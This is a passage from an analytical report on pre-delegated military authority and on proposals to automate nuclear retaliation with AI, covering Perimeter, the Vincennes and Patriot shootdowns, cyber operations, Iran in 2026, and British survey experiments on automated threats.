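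Secrecy made the bunker and command rockets harder to attack or jam, and Perimeter could reassure Soviet generals without being announced to the Americans. Podvig points out that Moscow did not explain its general policy of delayed retaliation either, and that Washington might not have believed an explanation. American officials had been highly skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

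The secrecy also led American planners to misjudge the risks. According to published accounts that Hines and colleagues describe, Carter's 1980 targeting directive suggested attacking the Soviet leadership and command system early in a war. Korobushin said that Perimeter would have made such an attack "futile." An American president who did not know about Perimeter might have struck Moscow hoping to prevent retaliation, and set off a much larger response than he expected.

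### Perimeter since the Cold War

In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was still on combat duty. Ryabikhin treats nearly everything else about the present system as unconfirmed, including reports that its central component uses artificial intelligence. Thompson believed in 2009 that Perimeter was at a lower level of alert than during the Cold War. No official source has said how many people now take part in its decisions or whether they can refuse to launch.

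Russia's public policy has changed more clearly. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use once Russia had "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Both versions appear to allow launch on warning. Podvig thinks the government may have chosen the wording to keep enemies uncertain, and he sees no change in the geography that made waiting the safer choice for the Soviet Union. If Russia has moved to launch on warning, it has given up much of the protection that Soviet procedure provided on the night of Petrov's alarm, whether or not Perimeter is still ready to act if Russia's leaders are killed.

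## Air defence, cyber operations and regional nuclear powers: delegation since 1988

No government has ever fired a nuclear weapon under authority delegated in advance, so the Cold War record consists of plans, tests and false alarms. Military units have often fired conventional weapons under such authority, and investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost second by second.

### The *Vincennes*

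On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was acting under rules that Washington had revised after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987. The revised rules made clear that a captain could fire first if another ship or aircraft showed hostile intent, which he had to judge himself.

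The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar to track many targets at once. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, and Rogers himself decided to fire. The mistakes came from the people using the system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that its sensor data were accurate.

The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, and military planes can answer in a mode that airliners do not use. A sailor received one such military reply, of a kind the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The reply may have come from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian airport and an air base. The sailor had aimed his query at the airfield, and the equipment did not follow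 the airliner unless he moved the setting by hand. The crew kept the F-14 label even though they never received the military reply again.

The officer who coordinated information on air targets then repeatedly reported that the plane was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. The ship's tapes show that it was climbing steadily, and his own screen would have shown the same. Two Navy medical officers suggested that he had experienced "scenario fulfillment," in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening rejects evidence that does not fit. Three other people on watch also believed the plane was descending, but their agreement may not have been further evidence, because investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently or had only heard his reports.

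Rogers's main adviser on air threats could have caught the error by looking at his console. Instead, he passed the report on as fact, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had his large screens set to show them. Those screens could not display altitude in real time anyway.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and he had less than a minute left to decide once the plane came within about ten miles. The first report of a descent reached him 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

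The senior officers who reviewed the investigation agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it probably had not been decisive. The plane had taken off from an airfield that fighters used, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept treating it as "unidentified assumed hostile."

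Crowe was not a detached judge, since he had given the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that account with the investigators' findings. Crowe had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour. Crowe also opposed the letter of censure that Crist had given the air adviser, and the secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn.

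In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers rejected incorrect displays. The *Vincennes* case is in some ways the reverse, because the crew did not look at data that were correct. It is also the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. A computer using its own altitude data would not have concluded that the airliner was descending. But if Crowe was right, it might have fired anyway, because a rule based on course, distance and silence would have fitted the airliner too.

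Rules like these also leave a great deal to the captain's temperament, and two American captains facing the same navy in the same waters judged the danger very differently. Weeks earlier Rogers had taken tactical control of another American ship, the *Sides*, and ordered it to fall in behind an Iranian frigate. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the captain of the *Sides*, Robert Hattan, recalls protesting the order by radio because he thought it would "inflame the situation."

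### The Patriot batteries and the shootdown over Kuwait

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The first error was in the battery's computer, which classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had authority to fire at such missiles in self-defense and had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this class were very broad and that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

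On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A false missile track had appeared, and officers reportedly ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The system was in an automatic mode, and it fired once the launchers were ready. If that account is correct, nobody decided to shoot, and the people giving the orders had not taken into account a setting that moved humans from in the loop to on the loop.

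The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a war with heavy missile attacks, which leave no time for discussion. But in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles, while American and allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. Almost everything the radars detected was friendly, so a missile report could easily be more likely false than true. The same was true of NORAD's displays in 1980, but NORAD's officers could telephone another command post and wait.

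People can make this kind of mistake without an automated battery. On March 2, 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and reports that all six crew members ejected safely. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) ranks the loss as the most consequential friendly-fire incident in a major American-led air campaign since 2003.

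The Kuwait shootdown is only partly comparable to the Patriot cases. According to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, officials familiar with the first findings suspected a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot, who may have fired three missiles. If those preliminary findings hold up, the cause was a pilot's judgment in a crowded sky, and a rule requiring human approval of every shot would not have prevented the shootdown.

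### Cyber operations

An air defence crew usually has a minute or so to respond, and a network administrator may have much less. Feaver and Geers ask whether such short response times justify giving military cyber commanders the kind of advance authority Eisenhower gave his generals. They find three reasons to do so: speed, surprise and specialization.

A cyber attacker may prepare for months or years, but once he starts, the damage is often done before a commander has collected any evidence. Feaver and Geers therefore think that advance authority for people may be too slow, and that some automatic defense is inevitable. The most advanced attacks also use a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so defenders have no signature to search for. A leader who wanted to write precise conditions in advance, as Eisenhower did, would have to describe an attack that nobody had yet seen, so the authority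 might have to be looser than the nuclear kind and reach further down the ranks. Because few political leaders understand the technology well, they may give better guidance by stating the results they want beforehand than by choosing between technical options during an attack.

The main argument against pre-delegating authority over cyber operations is that defenders often do not know who is attacking them. A ballistic missile has "a return address," as Feaver and Geers put it, while most cyber investigations end at somebody else's computer, hacked and abandoned. In 2008 malicious code got into the classified networks of the American command responsible for the Middle East. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps Russia's, but could not establish who was responsible. They could still respond by banning flash drives, because the code had arrived on one.

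The stakes in a cyberattack are also lower than in a nuclear war. The effects are often temporary and sometimes reversible, and the president will probably still be alive and reachable. Feaver and Geers conclude that the always/never dilemma hardly applies, so political leaders have much less reason to take the risk of pre-delegating authority.

They therefore favor advance authority for defense. A defender who blocks malicious data does not need to know who sent it or why, and system administrators already have the power to do this. For a counterattack they suggest much stricter terms. A commander might act against a foreign computer only if there was no other way to stop a grievous attack, and would start with the mildest step that worked:

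1. discard the hostile traffic before it reaches its target;
2. stop the malicious program on the attacking computer and leave its other programs running;
3. shut the attacking computer down, by a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by physical force.

Shutting down a computer used in a cyberattack is risky because it may also run a hospital or a power grid in an uninvolved country. Feaver and Geers would require positive identification of the attacker before any significant retaliation.

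The argument from speed supports this division, because once a defender has blocked an attack, most of the urgency is gone and a government can take days to decide whether to retaliate. Automatic counterattacks would also let a third party easily start a fight by routing an attack through the computers of a country it wanted the victim to hit. But Feaver and Geers doubt that pre-delegation would stay limited to defense. Nuclear pre-delegation began with air defense and spread to offensive weapons, and they think cyber pre-delegation is even more likely to spread this way because cyber weapons do less damage.

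American policy moved in that direction a year after their chapter appeared. In August 2018 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified directive that let him delegate defined authority for time-sensitive cyber operations to the secretary of defense. Under the Obama administration's rules, such operations had gone through a slower review by several agencies. That month a defense law also authorized the military to act in foreign networks to disrupt active and systematic cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, if national leaders found that one was under way.

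This delegated authority over planned operations to a cabinet member, which is quite different from letting a duty officer or a program strike back alone. But it gave the military more freedom to act outside American networks. Because the memorandum is secret, outsiders cannot compare its conditions with the ones Feaver and Geers proposed.

### Delegating early in a crisis

In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Giles David Arceneaux (2023) classifies countries by when they delegate nuclear weapons to military crews. He uses "delegate" to mean giving crews the ability to fire, with or without permission. Every government has to do this before it can use its weapons, so he thinks the usual question of whether a government delegates is the wrong one.

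Under what Arceneaux calls delegative control, crews have usable weapons even in peacetime. Under conditional control, leaders keep warheads, missiles and codes apart in peacetime but hand over complete weapons early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late in a crisis to hand them over, perhaps after heavy conventional fighting. Arceneaux places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China, historically, in the assertive one.

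Arceneaux argues that conditional control endangers stability, even though it avoids peacetime accidents and still has the weapons ready for war. He gives three reasons. An adversary may see warheads moving to their missiles and mistake this defensive step for preparation to attack. Military officers gain influence over nuclear decisions just as diplomats are trying to reduce tensions. The handover also takes place when information is at its worst and misjudgment is most likely.

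He applies this to the war in Ukraine. Suppose Ukrainian or NATO forces come close to crossing a line that Russia's leaders regard as vital, but don't cross it. Russia fits warheads to missiles as a precaution. Western intelligence detects the movement, and officials consider destroying the weapons before Russia can use them. Russian officers then have a reason to fire the weapons before they lose them. A nuclear war can start this way even though neither side wanted one or crossed the other's stated limit.

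Arceneaux concedes that late delegation leaves a country open to a first strike. Assertive control is safer for everyone else, but the country that adopts it accepts a higher risk that it will be unable to use its weapons. A government with a small arsenal and a powerful enemy may reasonably refuse that risk. His argument also rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because there have been few nuclear crises to test it against. The best-documented one, the Cuban missile crisis, partly supports him. Khrushchev tightened Moscow's control as the danger rose, the reverse of conditional control, and Pliyev's tactical weapons played no part in the crisis.

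Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, explains why weaker countries still delegate early. Accurate conventional missiles and better sensors have made command posts easier to find and destroy, and a country has far fewer command posts than weapons. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command posts, compared with about 500 targets connected with its missiles, bombers and submarines. Almost every major American military operation since 1991 has also opened with strikes on the enemy's radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed country, such strikes could amount to a decapitation attack even if Washington did not intend one.

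Press adds that Pakistan, North Korea and Russia need more from their command systems than a country that plans only to retaliate. All three rely on nuclear weapons to stop a stronger conventional army. To use them that way, leaders must follow the battle, know which of their own weapons have survived, order a limited strike, judge its effect and then negotiate. Modest damage to communications could make this impossible and push leaders to disperse weapons or delegate authority.

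### North Korea and Pakistan

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces that openly addresses decapitation. The law gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. It also requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately," following a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the nuclear command and control system.

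The two provisions are compatible if Kim makes the decision beforehand, as a British prime minister does in a letter ordering retaliation. The word "automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, not that a machine is involved. Outsiders have long disagreed about the same distinction in Perimeter because they lack the technical details.

Unlike Perimeter, the North Korean threat is public, so it could deter an attack on Kim. But its condition for retaliation is dangerously loose. Perimeter, by most accounts, required signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost contact with the leadership. The North Korean text requires only that an attack endanger the command system, and the attack need not be nuclear. The opening air strikes that Press describes might meet that condition on the first night of a conventional war.

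According to Arceneaux, a party commission holds North Korea's warheads in peacetime, and crews mount them on missiles after Kim authorizes their release. He finds no evidence that the warheads have coded locks, so the weapons themselves would probably do little to slow a launch. He stresses that evidence on North Korea is limited, and he infers early delegation largely from a doctrine that favors striking first. If the warheads were still in storage when Kim died, North Korea might be unable to carry out the immediate strike it has promised. To make that strike possible, Kim would have to release them beforehand, which is the early delegation that Arceneaux warns against.

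The evidence on Pakistan is even less direct. Pakistani officials maintain that a central body, the National Command Authority, controls all of the country's nuclear weapons, including short-range missiles meant for use against an invading Indian army. Skeptics doubt that central control could last in a war, because a short-range missile has to be near the front, where the enemy may overrun it or cut its communications.

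Pakistan's locks are the most concrete evidence about whether it has delegated launch authority. The United States offered Pakistan permissive action links, partly out of concern about domestic extremists. Pakistan refused because it feared that the Americans would build in a way to disable its weapons, a retired Pakistani brigadier told Arceneaux. It developed its own locks instead, and Arceneaux cites research suggesting that crews can bypass these in a crisis. Pakistan might want such locks because it plans to delegate early, or it might have no such plan and simply fear that its codes won't get through. The locks show that Pakistan could delegate quickly, but not that anyone has signed an order to do so.

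Britain turned down the American locks too, and Arceneaux concludes that outsiders can do little to change how another country controls its weapons. He sees more promise in reducing the fear that leads governments to delegate early, for example by no longer talking about overthrowing them. He admits that the more convincing step, moving forces away from their borders, could invite aggression.

### Iran's advance orders in 2026

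Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in 2026 its missile forces faced the situation that pre-delegation is meant for. On February 28 American and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls the country's ballistic missiles. Iran began to retaliate "within two hours," according to an Iranian claim quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

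The Guards had expected such an attack. Reuters' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026) reported on March 4 that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the war. A deputy defense minister said on television that every commander had named successors three ranks down. The doctrine behind this, mosaic defense, dates from 2005 and divided the Guards into 31 commands that could fight on alone. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) describes it as designed mainly to defeat a land invasion. Iran had not fully implemented the doctrine during its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, when Israeli strikes killed many commanders and Iran's missile salvos became smaller and less coordinated as the war went on.

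The best evidence that Iranian units fired on advance orders in 2026 comes from Iran's own leaders. The Jerusalem Post reported that drones hit the Omani port of Duqm on March 1 and injured a worker. Oman had been helping to mediate between Iran and the United States. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the attack was "not our choice." In Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026), he said the military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and acting on general instructions they already had. President Masoud Pezeshkian later said that the armed forces, "left without commanders, acted on their own authority," according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*.

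Both men had a motive to say this, since it shifted the blame for attacks on neighbors they wanted to placate. The Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* dismisses the claim of lost control as political rhetoric. It points out that Iran attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which suggests a regional plan, and that Tehran had threatened such a war beforehand. But a regional plan made before the war would also have reached the units as advance orders. The real disagreement is over who chose the targets. Reuters' reporting and the officials' statements are good evidence that units had advance orders, but weaker evidence that local officers chose targets such as Duqm themselves.

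The three-man council that took over Khamenei's powers decided on March 6 to halt Iran's strikes on neighboring countries. Pezeshkian announced the decision the next day and apologized. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reported that missiles and drones were flying toward Gulf states as he spoke. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates said that afternoon that they had intercepted more missiles. Azmi (2026), in *Why did Iran's president apologise?*, wrote that continued strikes could mean either that the order was not getting through or that hard-line commanders were resisting it.

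The order also left a loophole, because Pezeshkian had made an exception for countries from which attacks on Iran came. The armed forces' spokesman then said that Iran had hit only countries that had "provide[d] space for America." Associated Press noted that the American strikes were not coming from the Gulf states under attack, but a commander who wanted to keep firing could claim that the exception covered those states. Pezeshkian soon played down the apology after conservatives criticised it.

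Delegation did not protect Iran's leaders. The United States and Israel attacked them even though the doctrine had been public for about two decades. Delegation did keep the missiles firing after the leaders were killed, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) judges that the killings probably still reduced Iran's ability to coordinate its forces and respond effectively. Iran also widened the war, firing on Turkey, a NATO member, on March 4.

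Eisenhower's orders were meant to lapse once a commander could talk to the president again. In Iran, Pezeshkian said the new council had been in touch with the armed forces, but the attacks continued.

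## Proposals to automate retaliation with AI, 2019 to 2026

In Iran, people still decided when to fire after their leaders were dead. In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists suggested that the United States might need a machine to make that decision. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) took their title, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, from Perimeter's nickname. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack.

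### The argument from lost minutes

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles later cut the warning time to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expected newer Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it further. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles flying low on winding routes might escape radar altogether, and an enemy could open an attack by using them to destroy parts of the command system.

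At present the government detects an attack, decides on a response and then directs its forces. Under the proposal, the president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then watch for attacks, pick the approved response that fitted and send the order.

The proposed American system resembles pre-delegation, except that a machine would judge whether the president's conditions had arisen. It would also have weaker safeguards than Perimeter, which by most accounts waited for nuclear explosions and left the final step to officers. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that the American system would not necessarily wait for an explosion. It would combine launch on warning with an automatic response.

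Lowther and McGiffin also described three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they had as little time to react as it did and might agree to negotiate. They saw drawbacks in all three, and conceded that AI was "no panacea." A program cannot practice nuclear war over and over, as it can the game of Go. Lowther and McGiffin thought a narrow system that chose among planned options would be easier to build than one that learned and adapted.

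After a hostile reception, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had attacked a straw man. He noted that people also make mistakes, under stress or in groups that think alike. He wrote that the country had avoided disaster through layers of checks, and that an AI system would need them too. But in June 1980 NORAD took 29 minutes to formally conclude that there was no attack, so in a system built for a six-minute warning, nearly all the layers would have to be automated.

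### Submarines, sensors and software

The most common reply was that the United States can already retaliate after any attack, because some of its missile submarines are always hidden at sea. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that a country with such forces can "probably absorb some of these variations in speed." Lowther and McGiffin objected that a second strike comes only after a country has suffered a first. That is true, but a faster launch would not stop missiles already in flight. At best, it would save some American missiles from destruction and hit some weapons that the enemy had held back.

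Lowther's better argument is about communications. A surviving submarine is of little use if nobody can send it an order, and he feared that even the backup network might fail too soon. O'Brien (2019) answered in *Whither Skynet?* that cheaper and safer remedies existed, including mobile command posts, in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft, and British-style letters of last resort. An AI system would have the same problem, because it would need sensors to detect the attack and transmitters to send the order, and the enemy's first missiles might destroy both.

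O'Brien also doubted that the new weapons had changed much. Over a long distance, a Russian hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. Leaders could not tell exactly where it would land, but they would probably know how many gliders were coming. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a problem, though one that had existed for decades. Automation would help least against these missiles. Radar might detect one only in its last minute of flight, or miss it entirely, and then even a computer that could decide in a second would have almost no information to use.

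Another worry was that the data would be unreliable or missing. O'Brien expected an enemy to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to attack satellites and communications once it began. A Go program always has complete information about the board, but a warning system in wartime might have to determine whether a silent satellite had broken down or been destroyed. Horowitz added that an early-warning algorithm would have to be trained on simulated attacks because there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks.

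*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet program called VRYAN, which assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that fitted their existing fears, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

A third country could also hack or deceive an automatic system to start a war between its enemies, and a nuclear rival might try to disable the system before striking. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics from several countries faced a tense crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had a cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. A weakness in the software could therefore make a first strike more tempting even if nobody tricked the system into firing.

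O'Brien did not object to AI that helps analysts. In 1962, American intelligence had a photograph of the *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a Soviet naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and another of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two photographs until January 1963. If software had connected them in October, Kennedy could have learned about the warheads while his commanders were planning an invasion.

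AI has improved rapidly since 2019, as Lowther expected, and some of that year's doubts about what it could do now look wrong. But more capable AI would still lack records of real attacks to learn from, and satellites could still fail in a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a government's choice will depend mainly on how confident it is that it could still retaliate after a first strike. The less confident it is, the more it will be tempted to take risks with AI. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will soon expose missile submarines, because small vehicles have little power and communicate poorly under water. If he is right, the United States needs an automatic system less than a country with a small arsenal and a vulnerable capital does. Such a country may also have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning.

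### Lin's costs and benefits

Most uses of AI in nuclear forces have nothing to do with launching weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) calls it absurd to let AI make the decision to launch, and thinks nobody should worry about a word processor that completes sentences. He is mainly interested in the many uses between these extremes. He also writes that no serious proposal has emerged to give a computer the launch decision, which is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's article.

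Some uses of AI could make nuclear weapons safer. AI could predict which missile parts are about to fail, flag signs that someone with access to weapons has become unreliable, or recognize authorized staff by the way they walk. The last two would support the "never" side of the always/never dilemma by keeping unreliable or unauthorized people away from the weapons.

Using AI for early warning is riskier. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report. The record only partly supports him, because the satellites and radars showed no launches that morning. An AI system could have detected the conflict, as the officers did, but only if it had direct access to those sensors and not just NORAD's processed data. Lin's point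 is stronger for a system trained on simulated attacks, since a stray simulation would look exactly like the attacks in its training data.

Lin also insists that the danger depends on the weapons involved. A false warning is most dangerous for a country that might launch silo-based missiles on warning, and much less dangerous for one without such missiles. AI outside the nuclear forces could also add to nuclear risk. If a system had authority to attack satellites in a conventional war, it might hit some that the enemy also uses for nuclear warning, and the enemy could read this as the start of a nuclear attack.

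To sort the safer uses from the riskier ones, Lin suggests asking whether:

- mistakes would do little harm;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear way to tell whether the output is right;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- there is an independent way to limit the damage if it fails.

The case for using AI gets stronger as more of these conditions hold, though he does not combine them into a score. Automatic retaliation meets almost none of them. A mistake could kill millions, nobody reviews the output, and an attack can't be confirmed with certainty until the warheads explode. A launched missile could in principle carry a device to disable it in flight, as Lin notes, but an enemy might learn to trigger the device.

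Lin's concern has since shifted toward the people who use these systems. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, flood them with information and speed up escalation. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said that AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. Its use is most likely to grow in early warning, because existing systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

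### A Russian threat over Estonia

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. An aggressor could also use it to deter other countries from resisting an invasion. Under Schelling's theory, this might work because a computer will carry out a suicidal threat unless somebody has programmed it to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, published in January 2026.

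The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

Respondents then read one of two versions. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Intelligence agencies confirmed that this system was on, and a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

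The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) took part. Because there were so few MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each one both versions, in random order and with the milder wording.

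The surveys measured credibility by respondents' estimates of the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured effectiveness by how strongly respondents supported or opposed crossing it, on a seven-point scale. Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
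|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up significantly | 38.5% to 39.1%, not significant |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Lower, but not significantly | Support fell by about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of mistaken nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up significantly | 26.3% to 28.2%, not significant |

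The effects are modest. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 percent of the public still supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read. Nine percent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.02 for that result. If automation had no effect, a difference this large would appear about one time in 50. Since they tested the MPs on three outcomes, the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is nearly 6 percent, if the outcomes are independent.

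In the 2025 version of the study, everyone also first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Among MPs, replacing it with an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18. By these figures, a Russian leader could get about two-thirds of the total effect of an automated threat with an explicit one under human control.

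### Backing down without believing

The MPs thought the automated threat was no more likely to be carried out than the ordinary one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Fear of an accident does not explain this, because they rated that risk about the same for both threats.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, so MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the consequences of wrongly rejecting that belief could be so severe.

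However, the explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty about the odds in itself, as many people do. Greater uncertainty does not by itself make war more likely. Suppose one MP is confident that the chance of a launch is 39 percent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent. For both, the overall chance is 39 percent and the expected damage is the same.

Their other explanation, a political one, is that an MP who wanted to avoid war might find it easier to defend a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to one more threat from Putin. Automation would then be useful to both sides, since it would give the side that backs down an excuse.

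The questions were about the chance that Russia would use at least one weapon, not how many it would use or whether it could stop. So an MP might have thought the first launch equally likely in both versions but a longer nuclear war more likely under the automated one. The result could also be due to chance.

### From a survey to a crisis

Members of the public were randomly assigned a version to read, and MPs read the versions in random order, so the experiments can isolate the effect of automation on people's answers. It is harder to tell how well those answers predict decisions in a crisis. Respondents had no intelligence briefings or calls from allies, and they faced no consequences for a bad choice. In Britain, the prime minister would make that decision, not a backbench MP.

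Schwartz and Horowitz reply that leaders pay attention to public opinion and that politicians usually react to such experiments much as the public does. They cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which more than 98 percent of the effects went in the same direction in both groups. But in their own study the two groups differed on credibility, which is what the theory was about. The MPs' result is more relevant, and it suggests that experienced politicians may not accept that a machine makes a threat more believable.

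Respondents also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. The surveys therefore measured how people react once they know a threat is automatic. They could not show whether anyone would know this in practice, which is a difficulty any real government would face.

### How to prove that nobody can stop it

A government could test the system in public to prove its claim, but a test would show only that the machine can launch a missile, not that it will be on next week or that the leader has no hidden way to turn it off. The adversary would suspect a hidden switch, because any sensible leader would want one. Outsiders may not even realize what is being tested, as happened with Perimeter in 1984.

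Publishing the source code would reveal more, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think governments would refuse for fear of exposing a weakness. Lin points out that inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

This makes bluffing attractive. If an adversary believes a false claim that retaliation is automated, the government gains whatever leverage automation brings without the risk of an automated system launching by mistake. Other governments know this, so they have reason to doubt every such claim, including true ones. A leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make later threats believable, but a leader who is losing a war may not be deterred by that.

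Schwartz and Horowitz think some claims would be easier to believe than others. An autocrat known to distrust his generals might plausibly prefer a computer, and a leader facing defeat might gamble. Spies or intercepted messages could add evidence. They also argue that an adversary might hesitate even if it saw only a reasonable chance that the claim was true. Their experiments did not test this. The effect they found was modest, and if it shrank in proportion to belief, it would be about half as large for an MP who gave the claim a 50 percent chance of being true.

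The worst case is that Putin has automated retaliation and says so, but NATO thinks he is bluffing. NATO might then send its aircraft to test his resolve, and the machine would fire. If humans controlled the response, Putin could still look at what had happened and decide that Estonia was not worth a nuclear war.

### Rules and learned models

What a government delegates to a machine also depends on how the machine reaches its conclusions. A system with fixed rules, such as Perimeter, follows conditions that people have written, so leaders have made most of the decision in advance, much like a British prime minister who orders retaliation by letter. Engineers can read the rules and trace an error to a particular line, though they may fail to anticipate a case, such as the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

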